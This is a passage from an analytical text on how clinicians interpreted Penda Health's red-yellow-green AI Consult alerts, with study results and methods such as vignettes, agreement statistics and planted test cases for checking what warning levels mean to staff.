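The early warning scores in the Danish and London hospitals add up fixed points, so any nurse can work out why a patient has a 5. When a language model chooses the level, there is no sum to check. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes during each visit and responds with red, yellow or green. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year in supervised practice. A 2024 version of the tool had no colours and responded only when a clinician clicked a button, which many didn't do. The tool has run automatically since January 2025, and two large studies have recorded how clinicians responded to the colours.

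### How the model chose a colour

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions that Penda gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The electronic record calls the model whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on. Vital signs, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment each have their own instructions, which describe in words when to use each colour and give worked examples. The model returns one colour, a reason for it and a recommended action.

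| Colour | Stated meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Safety-critical issue | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open it |
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |

Penda had to rewrite the model's instructions to change how often red appeared, because the colours aren't based on a numerical score whose cut-off it could raise from, say, 70 to 80. To make missing vital signs trigger red, for instance, it added sample notes that lacked them, with red as the correct answer. One describes a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing, but nobody has recorded the child's breathing rate.

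Thresholds written in words can contradict each other. The instructions for vital signs list a respiratory complaint without a recorded breathing rate or oxygen level as yellow. A later rule and the example of the four-year-old both rate the same omission red, so even a clinician who had read the whole specification could not say which colour was correct.

Red also covers very different problems. It can mean that a pregnant woman may have dangerously high blood pressure, that the notes record "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C, or that a child with simple diarrhoea doesn't need the antibiotic on the prescription. All three produce the same pop-up, so a clinician has to read the reason to know whether the patient is in danger or the notes are incomplete.

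The meaning of yellow is even looser. Korom and colleagues define it as "moderate concerns", while a later trial of the tool defines it as "minor issues". In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the reporter explains it as "click me". The same report describes a yellow alert recommending that a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Yellow was reasonable because the model had only a raised heart rate to go on, but a clinician who took yellow to mean "minor" might not have opened the alert.

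### Silence and the green tick

Penda's first design for the automatic tool showed only red pop-ups. Testing showed that it needed a way to raise less serious problems without interrupting clinicians, so Penda added the yellow bell. But when no alert appeared, clinicians could not tell whether the model had found no problem or had not finished, so they waited. Penda added the green tick to end the wait.

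This matters for any graded warning whose lowest level is a blank screen. The Styrian delirium tool shows no icon for low-risk patients, so a nurse cannot tell from the blank space alone whether the tool has rated the patient. At Penda the problem could easily have returned after the launch, because responses became much slower once many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers then rewrote the code, cutting the average response time to under three seconds.

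### Fitting red to local practice

In early tests, missing parts of a patient's history triggered red too often. Korom and colleagues considered the requests for more history reasonable, but meeting them all would have required Penda's clinicians to change how they wrote notes too much. Penda therefore made red more lenient. The final instructions exclude details of little relevance, such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

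These changes probably did much to keep clinicians from learning to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. They also mean that red is partly defined by what Penda's clinicians usually do, so the same notes might be rated red in a clinic with stricter habits. The nurses on the Danish medical ward made a similar adjustment when they came to treat scores below 7 as normal, but only as an unwritten group norm, whereas Penda wrote its adjustment into the specification.

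Penda kept adjusting the thresholds during the first month of live use, so clinicians were learning what red meant while its meaning was still changing. Their ratings suggest that the early alerts were worse. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and 4% to 7% in later weeks. But they rated only one response in eight.

### The "left in red" rate

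Korom and colleagues studied the launch at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the alerts, so 57 had them and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Someone probably swapped two digits in the number of visits with alerts, which is 20,589 in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's summary. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff wrote the paper with Penda's staff.

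For clinicians without access, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, so Penda could compare the two groups on what it called the "left in red" rate:

left in red = visits whose last colour was red for at least one part of the visit ÷ all visits

The study also counted visits that began red, meaning that the first colour for at least one part was red.

| | Alerts shown | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Began red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
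| Began red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, at the end | 20% | 40% |

In the shadow group, where clinicians saw no alerts, more visits began red than ended red. Some reds evidently clear without an alert, for example when a clinician adds a missing detail they were going to record anyway. Without the shadow group, Penda might have credited the tool with those improvements. The group also allows the stricter test of compliance, which compares what clinicians did with the alerts to what they would have done without them.

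In the first month, the left-in-red rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the alerts than for those without them. This was worrying because Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good.

According to OpenAI's summary, clinicians often ignored red at first because they weren't aware of its importance. If so, they understood red as milder than specified from the start, which would be a mismatch but not drift. However, OpenAI does not say how anyone established this, and Korom and colleagues also mention that clinicians may not have seen or read the alerts. Red pop-ups did not appear reliably in the early weeks, and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model issued several red alerts, which recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The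 investigators could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

### Coaching and peer comparison

In March, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to respond to the alerts. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert. Each clinic had a "peer champion" who gave colleagues weekly feedback, and managers coached clinicians individually. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of the group they fell into. Many were surprised by their rank. Those who did well received recognition.

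The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Part of the fall came from a drop in the share of visits that began red, from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned what triggered red and avoided it. They also cleared more of the reds they got. Assuming every visit left in red had also begun red, the share of red visits that stayed red fell from about eight or nine in ten to fewer than six in ten. This is a rough estimate, because a visit can also turn red later.

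The left-in-red rate fell from 20% or less to zero among the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates, but clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest in the tool. The average of 20% therefore includes some clinicians who cleared every red and others who left many, much like the students in the alarm experiments who answered all alarms or none.

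The coaching sessions on real cases may well have taught clinicians what red meant. But a clinician who learns that they rank near the bottom has a reason to clear reds whatever they think red means. Penda had also fixed the slow responses and unreliable pop-ups shortly before the coaching began. The study had no group that got the repairs without the coaching, or the coaching without the rankings, so it can't separate these effects.

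### How often was each colour right?

Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. After the first month, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the shadow group. The ratings also give an observed rate for each colour, which here is the share of visits with that final colour in which a physician found a meaningful error.

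| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were in the right order for history, diagnosis and treatment, but they gave almost no information about the choice of tests. A clinician who noticed this and began to ignore the colours for tests would have lost little useful information.

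The same colour also meant something different in each row. Physicians found an error in 34% of visits with a green tick for treatment, about the same share as in visits with a red for history. This is a problem if clinicians take the tick as approval, as some seem to. One told the survey team that the tool "helps one know when they are on the right track". The specification defines green as no concerns, which encourages that reading.

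These percentages depend on which physician is judging. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the "errors" under a green tick may be cases doctors would disagree about.

Much less is known about yellow. Korom and colleagues describe one clinician who opened a yellow alert and ordered a swab to investigate a discharge, and another who added details about a child's loose stools. But they do not report how often clinicians opened yellow alerts, or a "left in yellow" rate. This is a large gap because yellow appears to have been the most common final colour for history and treatment, judging by the small margins of error in its figures. More than half of the visits left in yellow for treatment contained an error, so a clinician who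 came to ignore yellow alerts would have missed many chances to correct one. The coaching may have encouraged this, since turning a red into a yellow was enough to improve a clinician's score.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a separate team began a randomised trial at all 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

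Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

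A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red outputs. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, about 92% in total. They considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged the clinician's decision justified in 28.4% of all 1,000 cases. These include cases in which the clinician followed the advice, so the figure is not the share of refusals that were reasonable. The paper's flow diagram gives the breakdown.

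| What the clinician did | Cases | Decision justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel therefore disagreed with nearly all of the refusals and with most of the partial responses too.

These results are consistent with the fall in the left-in-red rate. In the trial, physicians judged whether a clinician had followed the advice, whereas in the earlier study the model's own ratings determined whether red had cleared. A clinician who did half of what a red alert recommended might well have turned it yellow. Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to follow the alerts. They don't report a left-in-red rate, so it is unknown whether the effect of the coaching lasted.

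### Why did so much good advice go unfollowed?

Clinicians may have read red as advice. Njeri told NPR that using the tool was like having a superior who says "you could do better there" or that you are doing okay. She found its recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. She is only one clinician and was speaking about the tool in general. But someone who sees red as advice might well take the parts that seem useful and leave the rest, as most clinicians in the trial did.

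That reading would be close to the specification. Penda requires clinicians to read and acknowledge a red alert but leaves every decision to them, so a clinician who does this and changes nothing has met the formal requirement. If Penda's managers expect clinicians to correct the problem or explain why they haven't, that expectation doesn't appear in the interface.

In some cases, clinicians must have lacked the means to act on an alert. Some used to write their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so alerts about the prescription came too late. Penda coached them to type during the visit. Others complained in the survey that the tool recommended medicines they could not get locally. Time is also short, since Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. In the 2025 study, visits took a median of 16 minutes with alerts and 13 without, and the extra time was concentrated in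 visits where the model ran many times. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, which leaves little time for extra questions and tests.

Clinicians also disagreed with some alerts. One complained of getting red for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Another said the tool exaggerated conditions that need only simple treatment. The panel judged 92% of refusals unjustified, but the clinicians may still have sincerely believed they were right. The panel also worked from records, while the clinicians had examined the patients and might have had reasons they didn't record.

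"Partly followed" may also sound worse than it was, because a single red alert often contains several recommendations. In one case from the 2025 study, a child's blood test showed anaemia that was missing from the diagnosis. The model flagged this and recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron tests and adding anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the published record shows no iron tests. A strict reviewer would call this "partly followed", even though the clinician corrected the main omission.

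The last explanation, that clinicians wrote their notes to satisfy the model, can't account for the advice they ignored. It could account for the improvement in 2025, when managers were tracking the left-in-red rate. A clinician can clear some reds by typing a sentence, even if the examination was no more thorough. Notes written with alerts were longer from the start of that study, and by the end typical notes were about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without. Language models that rated the visits found a larger reduction in treatment errors than physicians did (22% according to GPT-4.1, compared with 13%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had adapted to a language model's standards.

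The alerts probably did more than improve clinicians' notes, because prescriptions changed too. Physicians found inappropriate medicines in 52% of visits with alerts and 59% without. But the trial found clearly better notes and no significant change in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly. Both results would make sense if red affected clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

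### Did anyone ask clinicians what red meant?

Neither study reports asking clinicians what the colours meant to them. The 2025 survey asked whether the tool improved care, how satisfied clinicians were and whether they would recommend it, and it invited comments. All 36 clinicians with alerts who replied said that the tool improved the quality of their care, but 21 others did not reply. A clinician who took red to mean "stop, the patient may be in danger" and one who took it to mean "your notes need more detail" could both have rated the tool highly. The trial surveyed patients about their satisfaction, and its paper reports no questions to clinicians about the colours.

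The interviews with staff took place before the tool had traffic lights, so they could not record what staff first took red to mean, which would have been the natural baseline for measuring drift. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, on the version they used between February and October 2024. An earlier version of the paper, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, reports that clinicians grew more confident in the tool over time.

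Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the model's advice and the colours for 2,000 visits within a year of publication. Other researchers could then check whether clinicians ignored reds about missing details more often than reds about dangerous treatment. If so, the clinicians were probably treating red as two different warnings, depending on the reason given in the pop-up.

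## How can one find out what a level means to the people who use it?

A short questionnaire would have given Penda a first idea of what its clinicians took red to mean. Direct questions are easy to ask, but people can't always put into words how they interpret a warning, and some will repeat what they learned in training. So researchers have also asked people to rate fictional cases, planted fake threats in their daily work and spent months watching them work. Most of this research comes from health surveys, airport security and a classroom exercise in network security, and hardly any of it involved graded AI warnings, so a hospital would have to adapt the methods.

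### Asking for a probability, a severity and an action

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, about 11% of amber cases were events. Suppose the cases are hospital patients, the event is deterioration within 24 hours, and the requested action for amber is a repeat measurement within the hour. A researcher could show each nurse an amber warning on the ward's own screen and ask:

1. Out of 100 patients with this warning, how many will deteriorate within 24 hours? What are the lowest and highest numbers you would consider reasonable?
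2. When such a patient does deteriorate, how serious is it usually?
3. What would you do first, and how soon?

The researcher then compares the answers with the specification. A nurse who answers "about 3" and "look in on my next round" thinks amber is milder than the designers intended. A nurse who answers "about 11" but also waits for the next round knows the risk but has replaced the requested action with another.

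One round of questions can reveal a gap between what nurses take a level to mean and its specified meaning. Detecting drift takes at least two rounds, with the first ideally in the week the system goes live. Nurses should answer separately and without the manual, or they will just repeat what it says.

The Scottish avalanche survey showed that people's answers depend on the form of the question, so the wording has to stay the same in every round. The answer scale also needs to be fine enough for rare events, so that nurses can answer "1 in 1,000" for green.

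It also helps to ask nurses for two probabilities, the official one and the one they have found in practice. A nurse who says that the manual gives 11% but that the real figure is nearer 3% has understood the specification and doesn't believe it. A single question can't distinguish this nurse from one who never knew the official figure.

All the questions together might take each nurse ten minutes. The main weakness is that some nurses have never thought of amber as a number and will make one up to be helpful, so "I don't know" should be an option. Beliefs about probability are also a poor guide to behaviour, since students in the chemical-plant experiments responded very differently to the same alarm. Even answers to the third question show only what nurses say they would do, and nurses may give the official answer if they think a manager will read it.

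### Membership functions

A membership function shows how vague a level is to a particular person, which their best estimate of its probability doesn't. It records how well each probability fits a word or level, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In this invented example, two nurses have rated how well "amber" fits a patient with a given chance of deteriorating.

| Chance of deterioration | Nurse A | Nurse B |
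|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.2 |

Both nurses would probably say 10% if asked for a single number. But nurse B, unlike nurse A, also considers amber a fairly good description of a patient with a 40% chance of deteriorating. If an update to the system moved such patients from red to amber, nurse A would be much more likely to think something had gone wrong.

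If the nurses rate red in the same way, the boundary between the two levels is the probability at which red begins to fit better than amber. That boundary could move from 30% to 50% over a year while the best estimate for amber stayed at 10%. A questionnaire that collected only best estimates would not detect the change.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues measured membership functions by showing people two spinners with different probabilities and asking which one a phrase such as "likely" described better, and by how much. Comparing two spinners is easier than scoring one, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as probabilities are added. Eight probabilities make 28 pairs for each level, or 84 for a three-level warning, which is a lot for an operator to judge at the end of a shift. The functions also cover only probability, and because people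 read the same word differently for different events, the researcher has to name the event.

### Anchoring vignettes

Two nurses who both describe amber patients as "moderately ill" may have quite different patients in mind. Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people in different countries to rate their own health or political influence. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a correction called anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People rate themselves and then rate several fictional people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in those ratings show how each person uses the scale.

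King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from office. Respondents also rated five fictional people, including Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and feels that nobody in government cares. Relative to their ratings of these fictional people, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese, 40% of whom rated their own say below Moses's.

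To find out what an amber warning means to nurses, researchers can ask them to rate fictional patients and then a typical amber patient on the same scale. Suppose nurses on two wards rate how ill each patient is from 0 to 10. Of the fictional patients, Ana has a slightly fast pulse, Ben is breathing fast and needs some oxygen, and Cleo is breathless and confused, with low blood pressure. The table gives invented average ratings.

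| | Surgical ward | Medical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 |
| Cleo | 10 | 7 |
| A typical amber patient | 5 | 5 |

Both wards give amber a 5, so an ordinary questionnaire would show no difference between them. But the surgical ward rates an amber patient as less ill than Ben, and the medical ward rates one as more ill than Ben. The simplest correction replaces the rating with its position among the vignettes. The new score is 1 if amber is rated below Ana, 2 if equal to Ana, 3 if between Ana and Ben, and so on up to 7 if above Cleo. Amber then scores 3 on the surgical ward and 5 on the medical ward.

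If the ratings are fine enough, a formula that King and colleagues use to illustrate the idea gives a more exact position, with Ana at 0 and Cleo at 1:

position of amber = (amber − Ana) ÷ (Cleo − Ana)

This gives (5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or about 0.17, for the surgical ward and (5 − 1)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67, for the medical ward. Ben can serve as a check. His result is 0.5 on both wards, as it should be if all the nurses see him as equally ill and the wards differ only in how they use the scale.

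The medical ward's amber patients may be more ill than the surgical ward's, so the nurses could describe their patients differently, and accurately, while agreeing on what amber means. The researcher should therefore also ask both groups which colour they expect Ana, Ben and Cleo to get. If surgical nurses expect red for Ben and medical nurses expect amber, the two wards place the boundary between the levels differently. Giving Ben's details to the model would show which ward is closer to the system's rule.

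King and colleagues recommend asking the main question first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues, 2026) used one vignette for each boundary between neighbouring answers, so its five-point scale needed four. By that rule, a green, amber and red scale needs two. Some people will rank the fictional patients in the wrong order. The simple correction usually excludes them, but a statistical model can include them.

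Most of the work is in writing and testing the vignettes. King and colleagues tried a shortcut, asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, but it worked less well, partly because people found it hard to keep all the vignettes in mind. Their statistical model can save money in large surveys because only some of the respondents need to rate the vignettes. A ward with 20 nurses is too small for the model and would have to use the simple correction.

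#### The two assumptions

The method assumes response consistency, meaning that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the main question. This could fail if nurses are quicker to call a vignette patient such as Ben seriously ill than a real amber patient in the same condition, because with a real patient that judgement may mean waking a doctor.

The method also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone sees the same severity in a given vignette, apart from random error. A nurse on a lung ward might think that Ben always needs oxygen, while a surgical nurse might suspect a complication. Stating Ben's age and usual readings would reduce the problem.

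*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested both assumptions with surveys of people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Respondents had rated their own and fictional people's mobility, memory and learning. To test vignette equivalence, the researchers checked whether the perceived distance between two vignettes depended on who was rating them, and found that it varied by country. Within single countries, the assumption held for mobility in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, but not in Tanzania, Bangladesh, Indonesia or Vietnam.

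Response consistency did worse. Three sites had also measured people's walking speed, grip strength and memory, so the researchers could estimate where people placed the boundaries between answers when rating themselves. At all three sites, these boundaries differed from the ones people used for the vignettes.

These failures may matter less than they seem. More than 9,000 people rated the mobility vignettes, so even a small difference can be statistically significant, and a graph of the estimates showed little difference between countries. The test of response consistency also assumes that measures such as walking speed and grip strength capture everything relevant about a person's mobility, which is doubtful. The assumptions are probably safer for nurses on one ward, who have more in common than villagers on two continents, though they are less safe for comparisons between wards or professions.

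Heiland and Yin (2015), in *Anchoring Vignettes in the Health and Retirement Study*, analysed how 2,660 older Americans rated fictional people whose health limited their ability to work. Health professionals other than nurses tended to rate the same person as more limited than the general public did, mainly when the limitation was mild or moderate. A hospital could compare its doctors and nurses in the same way. But the analysis assumes that everyone pictures the same degree of limitation when they read a description (vignette equivalence), so it can't show whether the professionals used the words differently or imagined a sicker person. The study is also weak evidence about doctors, since only about 14 of the 258 health professionals were physicians.

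People may also judge unfamiliar cases less precisely. In *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions*, Huang, Wang and Zheng (2021) give the example of a 20-year-old with perfect eyesight rating the difficulties of someone who reads with a magnifying glass. Data on eyesight supported this idea when analysed with their model, which allows for more error the further a vignette is from a person's own condition. Vignettes for a ward should therefore resemble patients its nurses see.

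### Agreement between operators

Once the answers are in, a hospital may want to know how far its staff agree. The usual statistic for two people is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer.

Suppose two nurses see the same 100 warnings (60 green, 30 amber and 10 red) and each chooses an action for every warning.

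| Action | Specification | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient alone | 60 | 88 | 88 |
| Repeat the measurement | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Call the emergency team | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The nurses choose the same action in 98 cases. They would agree on about 78.5% by chance (0.88² + 0.02² + 0.10²), so kappa is (0.98 − 0.785)/(1 − 0.785), or about 0.91. Most researchers would call that excellent, but the nurses agree because they have both come to treat amber as green, and each leaves 28 of the 30 amber patients alone.

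The remedy is to treat the specification as another rater. Each nurse matches it in 72 cases, and kappa falls to about 0.39. All of the disagreement is over amber, which a single kappa doesn't show. It is better to report agreement with the specification separately for each level, which here would be 100% for green and red and 7% for amber.

Krippendorff's alpha suits larger groups. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement one would expect if the answers had nothing to do with the cases, Dₑ:

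α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count confusing red with green as worse than confusing red with amber. If all disagreements count equally, alpha is also about 0.91 for the two nurses, so it doesn't reveal their shared departure either.

Both statistics can also look alarming when nearly all cases get the same answer. Suppose two nurses leave the same 94 of 100 patients alone, and each picks a different three of the other six for a repeat measurement. They agree on 94% of cases, but kappa is slightly below zero, meaning they agree less than they would by chance. That is reasonable, because they don't agree on a single patient who needs attention, but someone who saw only the kappa might think the nurses disagreed about everything.

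### Planted cases in live work

Questionnaires and vignettes give people time to think. To see what operators do on an ordinary day, an organisation can plant cases whose correct answer it already knows. Airport security has the most experience with this. Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags, and software called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to flag it, and then learns that it was a test. On conventional machines, screeners judge the image themselves, without a graded warning.

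According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, airport security directors must check the results every month, and screeners who find too few of the fake threats must take extra training. The required score is secret. Actors also try to carry prohibited items through American checkpoints in about 6,500 covert tests a year.

#### Can operators tell that a case is fake?

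In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) reported that screeners recognised some of the fake images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) followed this up in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was oddly placed or because no terrorist would pack it that way. They considered 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

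Screeners at this airport found 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find, since unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. But they cite evidence that screeners who do well on the fake images also do well on a certification test, so the scores are useful for comparing people. The ratings don't show how many fakes the screeners caught by recognising them as fakes. Screeners also hardly ever see a real bomb, so they may misjudge what looks realistic.

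#### Planting cases changes behaviour

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting extra ones makes them less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that students did better because they had come to expect more targets, and that the benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones.

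This is good for airport security but a problem for anyone measuring what a level means. In the example with 10,000 cases, 60 of the 550 amber cases were events. Planting 50 more amber cases that are all events would raise the share of correct amber warnings from 11% to 18%, and operators might take amber more seriously because of the test. To keep the share at 11%, the organisation would also have to plant about 400 harmless amber cases, which would waste a lot of time. Planting a few cases at long intervals would influence operators less but take longer to produce a result.

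#### Injected attacks

Security operations centres are well suited to planted cases because both the attack and the alert exist only as data. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a free tool for planting them. The user picks recordings of network traffic from different stages of an attack, changes the addresses to fit the organisation's network, and replays the result into the monitored traffic or a separate copy of it. The centre's software then raises alerts as it would for a real attack. Because the user knows exactly what happened, the tool can check the analysts' reports automatically.

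Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 master's students, most of whom were not specialising in security. The students worked in 63 small groups and had 50 minutes to find two injected attacks. About half the groups used the alert software's default rules. The others used a version without 2,753 rules that were irrelevant to the university, such as those for chat programs. One of the attacks set off exactly one high-priority red alert. Of the 32 groups with the default rules, 9 reported this attack, compared with 17 of the 31 groups with fewer rules.

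The red alert was identical in both versions, so the irrelevant alerts around it probably made the difference. Many students may never have reached the red alert, and others may have opened it and thought it harmless. Only those who opened it would have misjudged it, but a missed attack looks the same in both cases. Rosso and colleagues counted an attack as found if a group named the right attacker and victim addresses, and they acknowledge that this can't show whether the group understood what had happened. The students also knew that at least one attack was coming and could earn a bonus towards their exam, so working analysts might miss more, despite their greater experience.

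To learn what each level means to analysts, a security centre could inject equally serious attacks that set off alerts at different levels. It could then record whether analysts open each alert, how soon they open it, and what they write when they close it. If analysts usually open the red alerts and close the yellow ones unread, they have probably come to treat yellow as safe to ignore. A short conversation afterwards could establish why.

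#### Where planted cases are not acceptable

On a real ward, a warning about a fictional patient could send a nurse to an empty bed, possibly away from somebody who needs help. Hospitals can use a simulated ward instead, as the Korean researchers did for their cardiac-arrest monitor. A child welfare agency could have an actor phone in a report, but the call would take up a screener's time while real callers waited, and an investigator must never visit a real family because of it.

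Even in network security, an analyst who thinks a planted attack is real might disconnect a server that people depend on, so someone on duty needs to know about the test and be able to stop it. Staff should also know that planted cases exist, but not when they will appear.

When a low score leads to compulsory retraining, as it does for airport screeners, people have a reason to look for signs of a fake. To find out what a level has come to mean, managers need only results for the whole team, not individual scores.

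Planted cases also need upkeep. GAO found that in every year it examined, some American airports had failed to send their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO also reported that in 2015 the agency that runs airport screening found deficiencies in its own covert testing.

### Watching people work and talking to them

All of these methods depend on the researcher knowing what to ask or plant. Observation and open interviews can turn up things the researcher had not thought of. Before their main study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about a list of technical faults that experts thought the fake images might have, such as wrong colours or a halo around the weapon. Four of them raised a problem that was not on the list, namely threats packed where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In the main study,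 this problem affected 26% of images, while no image had an average rating that indicated wrong colours.

Bassetti spent 13 months observing security checks at an Italian airport, recorded 35.5 hours of X-ray screening on video, and interviewed 24 guards and 14 police officers. One guard, whom Bassetti calls Olive, said she watches people's faces at the metal detector. If a passenger seems worried, she may send them back to take off their shoes even though the alarm has not sounded. For Olive, silence from the detector doesn't mean a passenger is safe, though she said management wanted her only to follow the procedure. A questionnaire about what the alarm means would probably have missed this practice, because Olive does it when there is no alarm.

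Bassetti also learned how guards saw an official test. Inspectors asked them to screen four complicated bags in under 30 seconds without stopping the belt unless they saw a bomb. A guard called Eve stopped it to look at a tangle of cables, and the examiner told her she shouldn't have. Eve complained that her job was security, "not... a race!" She and the examiner disagreed about how certain a guard needs to be before letting a bag through, but someone who saw only the test results might conclude that she was bad at reading X-ray images.

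An observer on a ward could note what happens after each amber warning and later ask the nurse about that patient. Nurses can usually explain a recent decision more easily than define amber. The observer might also hear how nurses describe the warning to each other, for example as "only an amber".

Fieldwork is slow and difficult. Bassetti needed six months just to get access to the airport. Security centres are also hard for outsiders to understand, so one research team, whose work Rosso and colleagues describe, trained three students as analysts and placed them in three centres. The students wrote reports on their work and met regularly with an anthropologist. People may also behave better when someone is watching, or exaggerate in interviews, as the Danish nurses may have done when they talked about ignoring a score of 3. A few dozen interviews at one site also can't show how common an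 interpretation is, so a researcher who hears "only an amber" from two nurses still has to ask the rest of the ward what an amber means to them.

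## How can a change in meaning be detected in everyday records?

A hospital's computers log every warning and much of what staff do afterwards, for longer than an observer could stay on the ward. If nurses who used to repeat an amber patient's measurements within the hour stop doing so, the change will appear in the records, perhaps long before anyone mentions it. Like measures of compliance and reliance, these records show only behaviour, not what staff think amber means. Most methods for detecting such changes come from factories and from the monitoring of surgeons, and they have rarely been used on responses to graded AI warnings.

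### What to log

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations can oversee AI systems. In its example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, senior staff use audit logs of both the AI's outputs and the clinicians' responses. The paper warns that incomplete logs can undermine this kind of oversight. For a graded warning, a useful log would contain at least the following.

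| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Level shown, and the score behind it | Comparing responses to different levels, and to cases just above and below a cut-off |
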